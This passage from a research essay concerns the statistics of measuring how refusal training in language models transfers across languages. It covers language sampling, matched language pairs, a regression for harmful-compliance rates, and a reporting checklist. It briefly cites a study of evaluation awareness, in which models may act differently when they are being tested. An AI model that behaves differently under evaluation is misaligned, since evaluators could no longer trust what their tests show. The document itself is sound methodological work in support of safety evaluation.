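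They tried the methods on results for 1,506 languages on a task in which models identify the topics of Bible verses. The next table compares the average over all the languages with averages over samples of 20 languages. The figures for random families are averages over ten such samples.

| Model | All languages | Languages that papers use most | Random families | MaxMin | MaxSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
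| mBERT | 13.7 | 39.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| XLM-R base | 11.0 | 56.8 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| XLM-R large | 10.1 | 59.7 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| Glot500-m | 14.4 | 54.6 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 9.6 |

Testing on the usual languages overstates performance about three to six times, probably because those languages have plenty of training text. Every other selection method gives a much more accurate estimate. MaxMin is not consistently better than choosing language families at random, although a single random sample could be unrepresentative. Avoiding convenience samples matters more than which of the more careful methods a researcher chooses.

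For alignment transfer, grammar may also be the wrong thing to measure, since text volume and shared tokens seem to matter at least as much for refusal. The same algorithms work with any measure of distance, so a researcher could run MaxMin on the proportion of tokens that two languages don't share. But choosing languages by their refusal rates would be circular.

Taking more than one language from some families also lets the researcher estimate r, the correlation between related languages, from the data. With only one language per family, the researcher has to guess it. Suppose a study can include 20 languages and r is 0.5. One language from each of 20 families gives an effective sample size of 20, while two from each of ten families give 13.3. The second design provides a third less information about the average, but it makes r measurable. A compromise is to take two or three languages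 from several families and one from each of many others.

### Comparisons that separate the links

Even in a broad sample of languages, ancestry, script and text volume remain confounded. For example, *Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that safety collapses in Indic languages and attributes this to their distance from English. It compares them with European languages using figures from a different study, in which a model rejected 83.0% of harmful requests in French and 82.7% in English. The paper calls this comparison "conceptual" but also describes it as strong quantitative evidence. French has far more text than most Indic languages and shares an alphabet with English, so the comparison can't show that linguistic distance is responsible.

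Matched comparisons hold some of these differences constant. Two closely related pairs, Persian (Farsi) and Tajik, and Hindi and Urdu, could help test the effect of script, but each pair also differs in other ways. Persian has much more text than Tajik, in which Ivanova found very high compliance, and Tajik has borrowed from Russian. Hindi takes many of its formal words from Sanskrit, while Urdu takes them from Persian and Arabic, so even the words for a crime may differ.

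Rewriting the same prompts in the other alphabet keeps the wording constant. If a model refuses more often when Tajik requests appear in Arabic script, vocabulary can't be the reason. But Tajik is rarely written that way in training data, and converting Persian to Cyrillic requires guessing the short vowels that Persian spelling omits. Serbian avoids both problems, because its speakers commonly use both the Cyrillic and the Latin alphabet and conversion is nearly mechanical. A Serbian comparison still can't separate the effect of script from that of text volume, because the Latin version also benefits from Croatian and Bosnian text.

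Isolating the effect of ancestry requires comparing languages that have similar resources but belong to different families. Estonian and Latvian are neighbours, both use the Latin alphabet, and each has between one and two million speakers, but Estonian is Uralic and Latvian is Indo-European. Georgian and Armenian are a similar pair, though each has its own alphabet. Neuwinger and colleagues excluded both Georgian and Armenian from their safety training, so their data already allow one such comparison.

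A single comparison of this kind can't separate the effect of ancestry from other differences between the two languages. Varying the source language helps. Suppose one copy of a model learns to refuse in Finnish, a close relative of Estonian, and another in Lithuanian, a close relative of Latvian. If ancestry helps transfer, the first copy should do relatively better in Estonian and the second in Latvian. If the model is generally weak in either target language, that would affect both copies and cancel out. This design still can't separate the effects of the things related languages share, such as vocabulary and grammar, and it needs several training runs per source language because the result of a single run may be luck. The advantage may also be small, since the Latvian-trained model of Krasnodębska and colleagues did badly in Lithuanian.

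The third comparison is between translated prompts and prompts that local people wrote. Neuwinger and colleagues made a partial version of this comparison by replacing some details in a translated template with local ones, such as a local organization. Native or fluent speakers rated the prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. But on the prompts derived from one standard test set, seven of the eight models complied with the localized versions less often on average than with the translated ones. One complied with 13.0% of translated requests and 6.0% of localized ones. These averages can cover different requests, because a judge model allowed local details only where they suited the template. A comparison limited to requests with both versions would be more reliable, though its scenarios would still have begun in English.

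Prompts written from scratch in each language remove that limit, but one set may be harder than the other. The solution is to ask both sets in both languages. In an imaginary study, a model answers these shares of harmful requests:

| Where the requests were written | Asked in English | Asked in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking country | 4% | 10% |
| Korea | 8% | 20% |

Korean raises the rate of harmful answers by 6 percentage points for the first set and 12 for the second. The second set is harder in English too, so language explains only part of its difficulty. Whether local origin makes Korean especially risky depends on the scale. The effect doubles in percentage points, but the odds of a harmful answer rise by nearly the same factor for both sets, 2.7 and 2.9. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

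*INCLUDE-2.0* applied similar reasoning to factual knowledge. Depending on the model, 9% to 58% of the region-specific questions answered correctly in English were answered incorrectly in the original language. Subtracting the corresponding failure rate for questions with no regional content left at most 5.8 percentage points, so most of the failures came from general difficulty with the language. The benchmark includes Hindi, Urdu and Persian but not Tajik, and its questions differ between languages, so it can't be used to compare languages directly.

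### One regression for harmful compliance

Matched comparisons answer narrow questions. A regression can combine them with the rest of the data. Suppose researchers train several models to refuse, each in a known source language, and test them in many target languages. For one request to one model, let *p* be the probability of a harmful answer:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + β₁ Text + β₂ Script + β₃ Overlap + β₄ Before + Tree + Map + Own + Source + Pair + Prompt + Model

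The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Text | Amount of target-language text in the model's pretraining, on a scale where one unit is a doubling |
| Script | 1 if source and target use the same writing system, 0 if not |
| Overlap | How often the two languages meet in training text, for example on pages that mix or translate them |
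| Before | Log odds of a harmful answer in the target language before the safety training |
| Tree | An effect of the target language that is similar for its relatives |
| Map | An effect of the target language that is similar for its neighbours |
| Own | What is peculiar to the target language |
| Source | How well training in the source language works in general |
| Pair | What is peculiar to this combination of source and target |
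| Prompt | How readily models answer this request in any language |
| Model | How readily this model answers harmful requests in general |

The β terms are fixed numbers that the researcher estimates. The last seven terms are random effects, and Tree and Map have the covariances that linguists use for grammar. If β₁ were −0.7, each doubling of text would halve the odds of a harmful answer, for instance lowering its probability from 20% to 11%.

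The regression must include Before because transfer is a change in behaviour, and a low rate may predate the training, as Olmo's did in Amharic. When a finished model's history of safety training is unknown, both Before and Source are missing, so the regression can describe differences between languages but can't measure transfer.

Where developers keep the figures for Text secret, a study could instead use how badly the model predicts ordinary text in the language, which anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of models represented sentences less similarly when the models predicted their languages badly (a correlation of −0.44). But this measure also depends on the language's script and on what the model learned from related languages, so it may absorb some of the effects the other terms should capture.

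Including an effect for each prompt accounts for the correlation between answers to translations of the same request. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tested refusal with 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indic languages, grouped its answers by prompt for the same reason. A larger study could add an effect for each prompt in each language, since a bad translation can distort the results for one language's version of a prompt.

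The unrelated-language argument depends on a prediction that combines several coefficients. This is the predicted change in harmful answers for a language that is unrelated to the source, uses another script and rarely appears alongside it in the training text. If the predicted drop is still large, relatedness, script and shared text can't fully explain the transfer. But few languages have almost no overlap with English, so this prediction will often extend beyond the data.

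### Does the tree remove what the study is looking for?

Related languages share words because of their ancestry, so Tree and Overlap can account for the same differences. Controlling for ancestry may therefore hide a real effect of shared words. If every Romance language benefits from words it shares with English, Tree can absorb part of that benefit, and β₃ will then depend mostly on differences among related languages.

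Overlap and Script are mediators here, so whether to include them depends on the question. A study of the total effect of ancestry should leave them out and include closeness on the tree as a predictor. It helps to report the results with and without Tree, because if a coefficient changes sharply between the two, the data can't separate that predictor's effect from the effect of ancestry.

A study of alignment transfer needs more than one source language. If all training is in English, each target language has one fixed distance from the source, and the effect of that distance is hard to separate from the effects of everything else about the target's family. With several sources, the same target can be close to one source and far from another, so it serves as its own control.

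### A tree of words and a model's own map of languages

Two studies support another objection, that a language family tree is a poor guide to what happens inside a model. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) measured how much languages share neurons. Arabic overlapped slightly more with French (0.479) than with its relative Hebrew (0.470), and much less with Swahili (0.161). *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) found that similarity inside the model was much more closely related to transfer than linguistic similarity was, but that study covered models learning a task from examples in the prompt, not safety training.

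*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) suggests that the language family tree is informative mainly among closely related languages. It compared a translation model's internal representations of 88 languages. Within subfamilies such as Romance or Bantu, languages with more similar basic words had more similar representations (a correlation of 0.65). Across all pairs, the correlation was only 0.13 by the paper's main test. About 82% of the pairs came from different families, where basic words are so dissimilar that differences in how far apart they are mean little.

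These findings support giving the language family tree less weight, and the regression can estimate how much, as with Pagel's lambda. Researchers can also check whether shared tokens predict results in new languages better than the tree does. Controlling for how similar languages look inside the model is riskier, because a shared concept of harm could itself make two languages look alike there, and adjusting for that similarity would remove the effect the study is trying to detect.

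Errors in the tree are easier to handle, because an alignment study can repeat its analysis on many plausible trees, as Verkerk and colleagues did. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of how languages use sounds to tell words apart, used 1,000 trees. *Global-scale phylogenetic linguistic inference from lexical resources* (2018) provides trees based on vocabulary for 6,892 languages.

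### Why 132 pairs are not 132 observations

A study of twelve languages can train in each one and test in the other eleven, which gives 132 source–target pairs. These pairs are not independent, because a poor training run in Latvian affects all eleven results that use it, and a weakness in Slovenian affects all eleven results from testing in Slovenian.

Suppose the result of a pair is the sum of a source effect, a target effect and an effect of its own, with variances A, B and E. For n languages, the variance of the average over all pairs is

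A/n + B/n + E/(n(n − 1))

The large number of pairs reduces only the last part. If all three variances are 1 and n is 12, the variance of the average is 0.174. If the pairs were independent, it would be 3/132, or 0.023. The 132 pairs therefore contain about as much information about the average as 17 independent pairs, and less if the twelve languages are related.

The Source, Own and Pair terms allow for this. Boguraev and colleagues used a similar structure in their study of grammar, with separate effects for the training language and the test language. Wang, Qin and Liu compared languages without a direction, so they gave each pair half of each language's effect.

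### How recent analyses treat languages

As of December 2026, no published study of alignment transfer appears to use a language tree in its statistical analysis. The closest recent work uses simpler methods. For example, *Clash of Languages* (2026) examined how the language of a question shifts models' answers on 14 political topics, and its analysis included separate effects for model, language, topic and their combinations.

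| Analysis | Outcome | How it treats languages | Allowance for relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clash of Languages* | Political neutrality | An effect for each language | None |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | Refusal | Compares each Indic language with English | None |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Correct answers | An effect for each language | None |
| Boguraev and colleagues | Transfer of grammatical mechanisms | Effects for source and target, plus grammatical distance | Indirect, through grammar |
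| Wang, Qin and Liu | Similarity of meanings | Half of each language's effect per pair | Distance in basic vocabulary and on the map |

Simpler methods are enough when a study measures every language its claim covers. A claim about five named Indic languages, all of them measured, doesn't need a language family tree. Simpler methods can fail when the conclusion is about languages in general. *Clash of Languages* estimated the variance due to language at 1.01 (interval 0.2 to 2.3), far above the 0.04 due to the choice of model. That interval comes from simulations that draw each language independently. If related languages shift answers in similar ways, even this wide interval is too narrow.

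### Testing on a family the analysis has never seen

A good way to check a regression is to hide some of the data and predict it. Hiding random answers is too easy a test, because other answers in the same language remain. Hiding a whole language is harder, but a model that has seen Spanish will predict Portuguese well. Jäger hid one language at a time in this way, which measures how well an analysis predicts a new language whose relatives may be known. A claim about unrelated languages requires a stricter test:

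1. Remove every answer in one family, whether its languages served as sources or targets.
2. Fit the regression to the rest.
3. Predict the harmful-compliance rate in each hidden language, with an interval.
4. Repeat for every family, and compare the predictions with those of a simpler regression without Tree and Map.

Tree can estimate how uncertain a prediction for a hidden family should be, but not whether the family's rates will be high or low. If the best prediction is 5% and the random effects for an unseen language have a combined standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 27%. A regression that ignores families will often give a much narrower interval, and the test will show whether the hidden languages fall outside it.

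To test transfer itself, researchers have to leave the language family out of the safety training as well as the analysis, because the model still learns from data that only the analysis excludes. Neuwinger and colleagues could, for example, repeat their training without Swahili and Yoruba and see whether the results in Zulu get worse. They already took the equivalent step for prompts by keeping every variant of a test prompt out of the training set.

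With so few families, these tests have little power. Neuwinger and colleagues' data allow only thirteen rounds, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' data allow none. Leaving out the tree doesn't remove this limit, and it makes the intervals narrower than the evidence justifies. A small study can make a narrower claim, rely on matched comparisons within families, or spend its budget on new families instead of more languages from the same ones.

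### When users matter more than languages

Developers may reasonably reply that they want to know how safe a product is for its current users. For that purpose, an average weighted by use is the right one, and a developer who has tested all of those users' languages does not need to adjust for how the languages are related.

An average can hide the languages that need attention most. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, other models outscored the overall leader in 36 of 91 languages, although the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Few developers can test every language. Bender cited a count of 347 languages with more than a million speakers, while the largest refusal experiment covered 60 languages. Developers have to predict results for the rest, and relatedness, script and text volume are again useful for this.

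### Models have relatives too

Language models, like languages, share ancestors. Developers build several sizes from similar data, train new models on the output of older ones and draw on the same web pages. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a family tree of language models and uses it to predict their benchmark scores. Studies often repeat an experiment on several models and present agreement between them as confirmation, but that agreement is weaker evidence when the models are related.

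*INCLUDE-2.0* partly addresses this by giving each model family its own baseline and its own rate of improvement with size. An alignment study can do the same with the Model term. With only three or four model families, reporting each one separately is safer, because a few models can dominate the total. In *Clash of Languages*, three models produced 84% of the 790 refusals.

A study's tools may also be related to the models it tests. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same Gemma model that they had used to write their prompts. The model's results were not unusually good, but such links are a reason to have people, or a model from another developer, check a sample of prompts and grades.

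### A reporting checklist

A study of alignment transfer should report:

- the set of languages its claim covers, the list it could choose from and the rule it used to choose;
- each language's family, script and amount of training text, or the substitute for that amount;
- the languages of the safety training, any earlier safety training, the number of runs per source language and which test languages have close relatives in the training data;
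- who or what wrote, translated and graded the prompts;
- results for every language before and after training, with harmful answers, refusals and unusable answers counted separately, and refusals of harmless requests alongside them;
- the weights behind every average, with an average by family next to the average by language;
- which kinds of dependence the analysis allows for, and the main results with and without the tree;
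- how well the analysis predicts whole families that it has not seen.
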